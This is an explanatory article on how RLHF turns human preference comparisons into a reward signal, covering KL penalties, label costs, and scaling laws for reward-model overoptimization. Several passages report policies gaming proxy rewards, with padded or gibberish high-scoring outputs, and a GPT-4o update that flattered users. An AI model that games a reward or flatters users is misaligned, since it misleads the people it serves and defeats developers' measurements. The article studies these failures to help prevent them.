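# Getting more from fixed human preference data: KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and active querying

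## How human comparisons become a training signal, and why the signal wears out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good tone. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which one they will pick, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that this network scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how it became popular for training simulated robots and Atari players without a hand-written reward. Developers of language models then adopted it.

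Human preference data usually consists of comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good summary of a court ruling can often tell which of two summaries is better. But each comparison takes a person's time, so developers want to get as much training as possible from the ones they have.

### From comparisons to a score

The process starts with a language model pretrained on a large body of text and, usually, fine-tuned on example responses. This model is called the reference policy. A developer samples two of its responses to the same prompt, and a labeler reads both and picks the better one. Each such judgment is called a preference comparison, or label. Some interfaces ask how much better the chosen response is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers mostly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training, according to Lambert's online textbook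 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A label records which of two responses won. Training needs a number for any single response, including responses nobody has judged. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two responses, and r is the score. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95% of the time.

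The reward model is the network that computes r. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built theirs in the usual way, by copying a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and training the whole network on the comparisons. Training adjusts the weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimizing the average of −log P(a beats b), where a is the response the labeler chose and b is the other one. The formula uses only differences in score, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores from separately trained reward models therefore have no common zero unless someone sets one.

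The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single score per response explains people's choices. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists what that score has to account for: helpfulness, honesty, format and length, but also the labeler's culture and the interface. The model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but such cycles do occur. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes cleaning and relabeling tens of millions of public preference pairs, reports that they occur mostly among near ties and in subjective tasks with several defensible answers.

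### Optimizing against the score, and measuring how far it goes

Once the reward model is trained, the developer can use it to score responses without asking people for more comparisons. The simplest method is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

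Both methods move the distribution of responses away from the reference policy. The standard measure of the distance is the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the log of how many times more likely the policy π has made a response y, averaged over the responses that the policy now gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

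Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt briefly half the time and at length half the time, and after training the policy gives the long answer 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gave the long answer, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had given the long answer only one time in a hundred, the divergence for always giving it would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats. KL divergence is large when the policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely produced. If labelers judged samples from the reference policy, they rarely saw those responses either, which is why people who work on overoptimization track KL divergence so closely.

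For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. It equals log n − (n−1)/n, a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used throughout their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Choosing between two samples gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, choosing among 1,000 gives about 6, and choosing among 60,000 gives only about 10. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate its KL from samples, and it is much higher for a comparable gain in reward. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the score or the quality. The same number of nats is therefore not equivalent for best-of-n and PPO, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two.

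### Why the score stops tracking quality

A reward model's score is true quality plus some error. Picking the highest-scoring response favors high quality, but it also favors responses that the reward model happens to overrate, and the harder the selection, the more of the second kind get through. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The share of any gain in score that is real then equals

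$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance in quality, 80% of the gain in score reflects a real gain in quality. Quality therefore keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. But in the experiments quality eventually fell, so independent noise of this sort cannot be the full explanation.

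They attribute the problem mostly to responses moving outside the range that the labels cover. Suppose, as in their example, that longer responses were always better among those people judged. The reward model then learns to reward length, which is correct on that data. Optimization makes responses longer than any a labeler has read, and the reward keeps growing after the benefit has stopped. There are no labels at those lengths to correct the error, and optimization favors the responses whose reward is most overestimated. Gao and colleagues note that they had seen this in practice, with optimized policies writing very long answers where a short one would be preferable. In earlier work that Gleave and Irving cite, reinforcement learning even produced gibberish that scored highly.

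The labels are as accurate as when people gave them, but they apply to responses that the policy no longer writes. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's output and retrain the reward model. Lambert reports that Meta collected preference data in 14 stages for Llama 2, a 2023 model.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same source. In overoptimization, the policy really does get better at earning the reward model's score, but the score is the wrong target. A developer who checks the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original data may find nothing wrong, because those comparisons, like the training data, involve responses unlike the ones the policy now produces.

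### What a label costs

Gleave and Irving estimate the labor needed to collect human comparisons. A well-known summarization project used just under 100,000 of them. At five minutes each, one person working 40 hours a week would need over four years to make them all.

Five minutes per comparison is on the slow side. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators and found that a plain choice took just under a minute, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons take about nine months. When the evaluators also explained their reasoning aloud, each comparison took roughly six minutes, close to the older estimate. But faster labeling can make the comparisons less reliable. Gleave and Irving recount an earlier summarization project with 60,000 comparisons, in which the policy learned to do little more than copy an article's opening sentences. Its researchers suspected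 that hurried labelers had favored copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate.

Prices vary just as much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 10 to 70 cents per comparison. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes, and a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week. Others would probably pay more, since some of the paper's authors labeled without pay and the pairs already existed. The vendor for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a dataset covering five countries, paid annotators between 28 and 90 dollars an hour. At those rates, a one-minute comparison costs about 50 cents to 1.50 dollars in wages, and a five-minute one about 2.30 to 7.50 dollars. Lambert describes a contract of around 500,000 dollars, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches.

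Developers can also have language models judge the pairs, at a fraction of the price. The Skywork team compared three labeling methods against its human-verified labels. Language models alone matched those labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people working without language models matched 81% and 76%. Language models given human guidance and similar pairs already labeled by people matched 93% and 84%. This comparison may slightly favor the last method, because the original annotators could also consult language models. The best results still depended on human labels, so those labels remain worth saving even when machine labels are cheap.

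### Labels that disagree, and two kinds of uncertainty

People also disagree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 sampled pairs. Part of the uncertainty about any comparison is therefore noise in human judgment, called aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels do not remove. For example, the Skywork annotators saw many pairs in which a user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. A thousand labels on such a pair would show that people split about evenly, but the next person's choice would still be just as hard to predict.

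Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels reduce it. A reward model trained on no comparisons of legal advice may be uncertain which of two contract clauses is better, even when every lawyer would choose the same one.

A single reward model can output a probability near one half in both cases, so that probability alone may not distinguish them. Someone choosing pairs for labelers wants the contract clauses, not the rival requests for clarification. Someone penalizing doubtful scores during optimization also wants to know where the reward model lacks data. The usual approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning is that models with enough data should agree, even if they agree on a probability near one half.

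### A gold reward model in place of people

To find out when quality starts to fall, a researcher has to measure true quality repeatedly during optimization, for many reward models and dataset sizes. Doing this with human labelers would take far more labels than the training itself. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the labelers with a large reward model and defined its score as the true quality. Most of the later evidence on overoptimization relies on the same substitution.

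Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of these pairs and used the rest to train much smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with both models. Because the gold model is easy to query, they could track the gold reward throughout optimization. They shifted and scaled the scores so that the initial policy's mean score was zero and the gold scores had a variance of one.

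Using a gold model in place of people makes the problem easier in at least two ways. First, the gold model labels pairs consistently, so its labels contain no aleatoric noise, whereas human annotators disagree on a fifth of pairs or more. Such experiments therefore probably underestimate how much human data is needed. Second, the gold and proxy models come from the same family of networks, so they may share mistakes that a person would not make. Gao and colleagues mention this correlation as a reason the results might not transfer.

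A gold reward model can reveal a gap between the proxy and the labels, but not between what labelers choose and what they want. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Tests with a small share of users had looked good. A gold reward model built from the same ratings would also have given the flattering answers high scores, so its score would not have declined.

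Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes an alternative that keeps real human data. Researchers at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized against one model and used the other as the check. This brings back the noise of human labels, but any bias the labelers share ends up in both halves, so this check cannot detect flattery either.

### Two goals and how to measure them

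KL penalties and reward-model ensembles use the existing labels and require no extra work from labelers. They are meant to allow more useful optimization against a reward model before quality falls. Developers use active querying earlier, when they choose which pairs to send to labelers. It still requires human judgments, but is meant to reach the same result with fewer.

A KL penalty or an ensemble can be judged by the peak gold reward and the KL divergence at which it occurs. The peak reward matters more, because a method that moves the peak from 10 nats to 20 without raising it gives the developer more room for error in deciding when to stop, but doesn't improve the best available policy. The position of the peak is only comparable between runs that use the same optimization method, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning produce different amounts of KL divergence for a similar amount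 of optimization.

Active querying is measured by label efficiency, the ratio of the number of labels two methods need to reach the same performance. If random selection needs 10,000 comparisons to bring a reward model to some level of accuracy and active querying needs 8,000, the ratio is 1.25 and active querying uses a fifth fewer labels. Performance is easiest to measure as accuracy at predicting choices, but Lambert points out that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. A fifth fewer labels could also easily take more hours to collect, if the acquisition rule favors close calls that take a labeler five minutes over obvious ones that take ten seconds.

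## Estimating how much optimization a given number of labels supports

A developer with a fixed set of labels needs to know how far to optimize before quality falls, and whether more labels would allow much more optimization. The best evidence on both comes from experiments with gold reward models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out how the number of labels limits the gain.

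### The shape of the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxies of different sizes, all trained on the same 90,000 gold-labeled comparisons. When they plotted the gold reward against KL divergence, the results for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning followed two slightly different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

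R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL behaves like a squared distance, so its square root measures how far the policy has moved. α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how quickly that rate falls. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses outside the range that the labels cover. Ordinary noise in the proxy lowers α instead.

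Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so the main reason to trust them is how well they predict. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still matched the gold scores when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning they could only run a weaker test, refitting the curve to the early part of runs they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula must also be wrong very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. They tried versions without this flaw, but those either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient.

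Larger proxies have a smaller β, so their curves peak later and higher. In reinforcement learning, a single α fit every proxy size. Policy size mattered much less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. The proxy reward is the only score a developer can track without collecting more human labels, but the developer cannot calculate from it where the gold reward peaks.

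Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the general pattern in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using openly available models: a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. With accurate labels, they had trouble seeing any decline in the gold score under best-of-n, even at n = 12,500, which is about 8.4 nats. They had to flip a quarter of the labels to make the decline visible. A developer who uses best-of-n with tens of thousands of accurate labels may therefore run out of computing power before the gold score peaks.

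PPO reaches much higher KL divergences. Coste and colleagues cut off their plots at a KL of 150, though a few runs went past that. Their KL values for PPO come from an approximation that is accurate only while the trained and initial policies are close, so they aren't comparable with KL values from other papers.

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments of which response was better. The reinforcement learning curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

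### Finding the peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad KL^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β − β log d, and the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad KL^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

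A made-up best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. If a worse reward model has the same α but twice the β, the maximum gain halves to about 0.63, and the peak moves to about 1.6 nats, which is best-of-12. Using best-of-1,400 with the worse reward model would give no gain, because its curve returns to zero at d = 2.5.

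In reinforcement learning, the peak depends exponentially on β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79, at about 20 nats. Raising β by a quarter, to 0.5, moves the peak down to 7.4 nats and cuts the gain to 1.36. A KL budget that suited one reward model may therefore be far too large for another that seems only slightly worse.

Fortunately, both curves are fairly flat near the top. The share of the peak gain that a policy keeps depends only on how its KL compares with the KL at the peak, whatever α and β are:

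| KL as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 75% | 85% |
| ½ | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL loses less of the gain than going to double, and for best-of-n it also requires far fewer samples. In the first example, half the ideal KL is about 3.1 nats, which takes 61 samples per prompt instead of 1,400 and still gives 91% of the gain.

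The flat top also makes the peak hard to locate from a few measurements. Suppose the developer in that example doesn't know the curve and measures quality at best-of-6 and best-of-61. Two exact measurements would be enough to recover α and β. But if the second were 0.05 standard deviations too high, the fitted curve would peak at about best-of-15,300. If it were too low by the same amount, the fitted curve would peak at about best-of-330. On the true curve, either choice would lose less than 4% of the peak gain, but the larger n would take about 46 times as much computing. When measurements are this rough, it makes sense to choose the smaller n.

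The conversion from nats to n is also approximate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula, log n − (n−1)/n, is an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to give the same response twice among the n samples, as with long answers. It can be far off for short ones. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

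### Fewer labels in the 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues also trained proxies on smaller sets of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them raised the gold reward very little. Above that threshold, more data helped all of them, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not reach the threshold with much less data, though Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results.

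The small sets might have failed because they gave the proxies too few training steps. To check, the researchers compared proxies trained for four passes through 2,000 comparisons with proxies trained for the same number of steps in one pass through 8,000. A proxy that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693, and lower is better. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. The extra passes did not change the gold reward after optimization, while the extra data raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues chose these sizes because performance jumps between them, so the advantage of new data is probably smaller for a developer who already has 50,000 comparisons.

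They could not find a formula for the effect of data size. More labels gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β did not change as regularly with the number of labels as with the size of the proxy.

A developer can measure validation loss without a gold model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they trained on. But Coste and colleagues found that small differences in loss don't predict which proxies will be overoptimized. They trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random seed. The proxy with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. A large drop in validation loss is still a good sign, but a developer can't tell from it how many nats the new reward model can support.

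### A limit set by both labels and KL

Aouad and colleagues ask how much reward M labels can support, however cleverly a developer uses them. They start from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these responses eligible as answers, and each response has probability p of being eligible. The reference policy picks among the eligible responses without knowing their rewards. The developer has M labeled comparisons between responses in the pool and a KL budget K, which is the most that the policy may diverge from the reference policy. The expected gain in gold reward is then at most

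$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. More optimization could still help if K is smaller, but if the label term is smaller, only more labels can raise the limit.

The proof treats the two limits separately. The KL limit follows from a standard inequality that bounds how far changing a probability distribution can move an average. Because the reference policy's choice doesn't depend on reward, the reward of its pick varies around the mean with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The limit grows with the square root of K, like the early part of the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Earlier theory, such as *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment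 in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), related reward to KL in similar ways but left out the number of labels.

The label limit follows from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The developer knows nothing about the rewards of unlabeled responses, so picking one gives an average reward. Any gain has to come from labeled responses that are eligible for the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of them. Even if the developer knew their exact rewards, they could do no better than pick the best one. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the label term. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option to ignore the labels and take an average response.

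The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The ceiling holds even if the developer has perfect knowledge of the labeled responses, so it also holds when the labels are noisy.

The most a developer can achieve may be well below the ceiling, but Aouad and colleagues show that a careful design can get fairly close. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which uses up the M labels and ranks the whole set. The policy then picks the highest-ranked eligible response, or the best of a random few if K is small. When M and K are very large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Their guarantee applies only if p√(2M) is at least 4, which requires at least 80,000 labels when p is 0.01.

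The formula also doesn't describe how quality declines after the peak. In the theoretical construction, quality never declines, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the labels. Trained reward models fall short of that estimate, which is why Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall.

### What more labels would buy

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). With a smaller budget, some of what the labels could support goes unused. A larger one can't raise the ceiling and adds to the risk of overoptimization. The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Here p is 0.01, an arbitrary choice:

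| Labels | KL at which the two limits meet | Equivalent best-of-n | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | about 550 | 3.26σ |
| 20,000 | 6.0 nats | about 1,100 | 3.46σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | about 5,400 | 3.90σ |

Going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels raises the ceiling by about 6%, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by about 20%. At 50 cents per comparison, based on one-minute judgments and the lower wages mentioned earlier, the first increase would cost $5,000 and the second $45,000. The KL budget also grows slowly, by about 0.7 nats with each doubling of the labels and about 2.3 nats with each tenfold increase. In best-of-n, this means the number of samples should grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels.

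Because the ceiling rises slowly as labels are added, cutting a dataset in half lowers it by only a few percent, as long as what remains is well above the level at which the reward model learns almost nothing. Slow growth also means that small improvements in quality can help as much as adding many labels. In this example, a method that raised the gain by 6% would do as much as doubling a dataset of 10,000 comparisons.

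These percentages depend on p, which is hard to determine. Taken literally, p is the fraction of all responses in the pool that could answer a given prompt. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels would raise the ceiling by 14% if p were 0.1 and by 32% if p were 0.001. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another, and they don't estimate it.

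However, rewards in their model are independent, so a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it. A real reward model generalizes, so it can learn from a thousand comparisons that correct code is better than broken code and apply this to a program nobody has judged. In their own experiments, the test prompts were different from the training prompts, so hardly any labeled response could have been an answer to a test prompt. With p close to zero, the formula would have allowed almost no gain, but the proxies helped. It is therefore safer to use the formula to estimate how fast the gain grows with M than to estimate the ceiling.

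The theorem also assumes that the developer chose the pairs without knowledge of the rewards. Active querying breaks this assumption when it uses a reward model trained on earlier labels to choose the next pairs. Collecting new comparisons on the output of a policy trained on the first batch breaks it too. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what these methods can achieve, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

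Which samples get labeled may matter a great deal. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a simple case in which the proxy overrates a set of bad responses that the initial policy rarely writes. If experts rate ordinary samples from that policy, the number of ratings needed to fix the proxy is inversely proportional to how often the policy writes those responses. If the developer instead picks samples with the proxy's likely errors in mind, the number needed doesn't depend on how rare the responses are.

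### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. The gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt, giving 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on subsets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. To measure the gain, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, tried best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

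If labels are the limiting factor, this peak should grow with √log M. For ten proxies with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve of that form accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain (R² = 0.992). A curve in √M accounted for 80.3%, and a straight line in M for 57.1%. All three had two free coefficients.

A curve in log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, and for this size of proxy a statistical test could not distinguish it from √log M. With noisy labels, log M fit very slightly better. For the two larger proxies trained on accurate labels, √log M fit significantly better. The experiments give strong evidence that gains grow far more slowly than the number of labels, or even its square root, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The difference between the two logarithmic curves hardly matters for most budgeting decisions.

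For the noisy version, the researchers sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always preferring the response with the higher gold reward. This flipped 33.6% of the labels, more than the roughly 20% disagreement that *TaP* found among human annotators. The R² for √log M fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, but the general pattern held. They did not test noisy labels with the largest proxy.

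The fit starts at 600 comparisons, well below the 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed before they learned much, so that threshold may be specific to the older models. The newer proxies started from much more capable pretrained models, which could plausibly learn more from a few hundred labels.

The results are harder to apply to ordinary datasets because Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M by adding prompts. Their smallest dataset covered two prompts, and one with 9,000 comparisons would cover only 30. Developers who pay for human labels usually spread them over many more prompts. The same number of labels might support more optimization that way, or the gain might grow at a different rate. The experiments don't show which, if either, is true because they don't vary the number of labels and the number of prompts separately.

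Neither these experiments nor those of Gao and colleagues used human judgments to measure quality. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the largest relevant dataset of human judgments, 15 million pairs of forum answers labeled by readers' votes. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as ones with inserted factual errors, the models' loss fell steadily as the data grew. On questions with a correct answer, it fell mainly for the larger models. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not clearly improve the results. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because those tests favor certain styles, such as longer answers, while the reward models' scores came to depend less on style during training.

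They measured how well the reward models predicted choices, not how far a policy could optimize against them, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the √log M formula. But the results do suggest that the value of another 10,000 labels depends on what those labels are about. They also found that reward models trained on ordinary preference data did better if they were first trained on forum votes, especially when the preference data was scarce, and this benefit isn't reflected in the number of labels purchased.

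It is also unclear how the formula applies to reinforcement learning. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested exponential tilting, which gives higher-scoring responses more weight, as ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would. They found the same pattern, but they applied the weights to the same 8,192 samples per prompt and did not train a policy.

PPO uses more nats than best-of-n to reach a similar reward, so a developer who stopped PPO at the 5.3 nats in the example above might stop long before the peak. A more sensible starting point is the KL at which an earlier PPO run with a similar reward model peaked. The formula suggests that this limit should grow only slowly as labels accumulate, but nobody has yet tested how slowly for PPO.

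## Setting a KL penalty and knowing what it does

A developer who knows roughly how many nats a reward model can support still has to keep the policy within that distance during training. The usual way is to add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Researchers agree on what the penalty does to an ideal optimizer, but disagree about whether it produces a better policy than stopping training earlier.

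### The penalized objective and its exact solution

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The KL-penalized objective is the average reward-model score of the policy's responses minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where λ is the penalty coefficient. Moving another nat away from the reference policy is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than λ points. Many papers call this coefficient β, but it is unrelated to the β in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted.

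The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The best policy, π*, multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/λ), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives λ log Z − λ D_KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

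Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a plain answer 60% of the time, a thorough answer 39% of the time, and an answer padded with invented references 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, but their true quality is 0, 1 and −2. The reward model is wrong only about the third, which labelers rarely saw.

| λ | Plain | Thorough | Padded | KL (nats) | Average score | Average true quality |
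|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.97 | 1.99 | −0.69 |

A coefficient of λ = 2 improves the policy. At λ = 1, the score is higher still, but quality falls slightly below its starting level. At λ = 0.5, the policy gives the padded answer more than half the time. The odds of the padded answer over the plain one are multiplied by about 20 (e³) at λ = 1 and about 400 (e⁶) at λ = 0.5. A response that is rare under the reference policy is therefore likely to stay rare when the penalty is strong, but it can become common when the penalty is weak.

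The solution depends only on the ratio r/λ, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. A value of λ that worked with one reward model is therefore a poor guide for another, unless their scores vary by similar amounts.

### Fixed coefficient, target KL, hard cap or resets

The simplest choice is to fix λ for the whole run, but finding a good value takes several runs. In one comparison discussed below, researchers tried six values between 0.03 and 0.08 for a small summarization model and four between 0.04 and 0.10 for a larger one.

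A developer can instead choose a target KL. The training program then measures the KL during training, raises λ when the KL is above the target, and lowers λ when it is below. A third option is a hard cap, which the KL may not exceed. For an ideal optimizer and a well-behaved reward model, all three methods lead to the same set of policies. In the example above, a cap of 0.27 nats gives the same policy as λ = 1.

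If the coefficient is fixed, switching to a reward model whose scores are more spread out will move the policy further from the reference policy. With a target or a cap, the KL stays at or below the value the developer set, even if the new reward model is worse and overoptimization starts at a lower KL. Since overoptimization depends on how far the policy has moved, a target is usually easier to reason about than a coefficient.

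The fourth option is to reset the reference policy by replacing it with the current policy every few hundred steps. The penalty then applies to the distance from the new reference. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/λ), so k rounds at λ give the same policy as one round at λ/k. In theory, then, resets only weaken the penalty in stages, but in practice they have sometimes done much better than simply weakening the penalty.

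### Comparing a penalty with early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty sizes with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, at a lower KL. But the gold reward at any given KL was the same whatever the penalty, so for the gold reward, the penalty was in effect early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two rewards, so the researchers left it out of all their other experiments.

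We would expect the higher proxy reward from the exact solution to the penalized objective. No other policy at the same KL has a higher average proxy reward, because it would then do better on that objective. The penalty discourages changes that increase KL without raising the proxy reward. But the proxy reward is the objective's only measure of quality, so avoiding those changes may not improve actual quality, and in these experiments it made no measurable difference.

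Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. PPO also discourages each update from moving the policy far from its recent version, which slowed KL growth even in their runs without an explicit penalty. They don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

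In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) got a different result. They trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial language model, provided the preference labels and judged the final responses. Although every run used early stopping, adding a KL penalty raised by 4 to 9 percentage points the share of responses that beat a reference response. This suggests that the penalty isn't just another form of early stopping.

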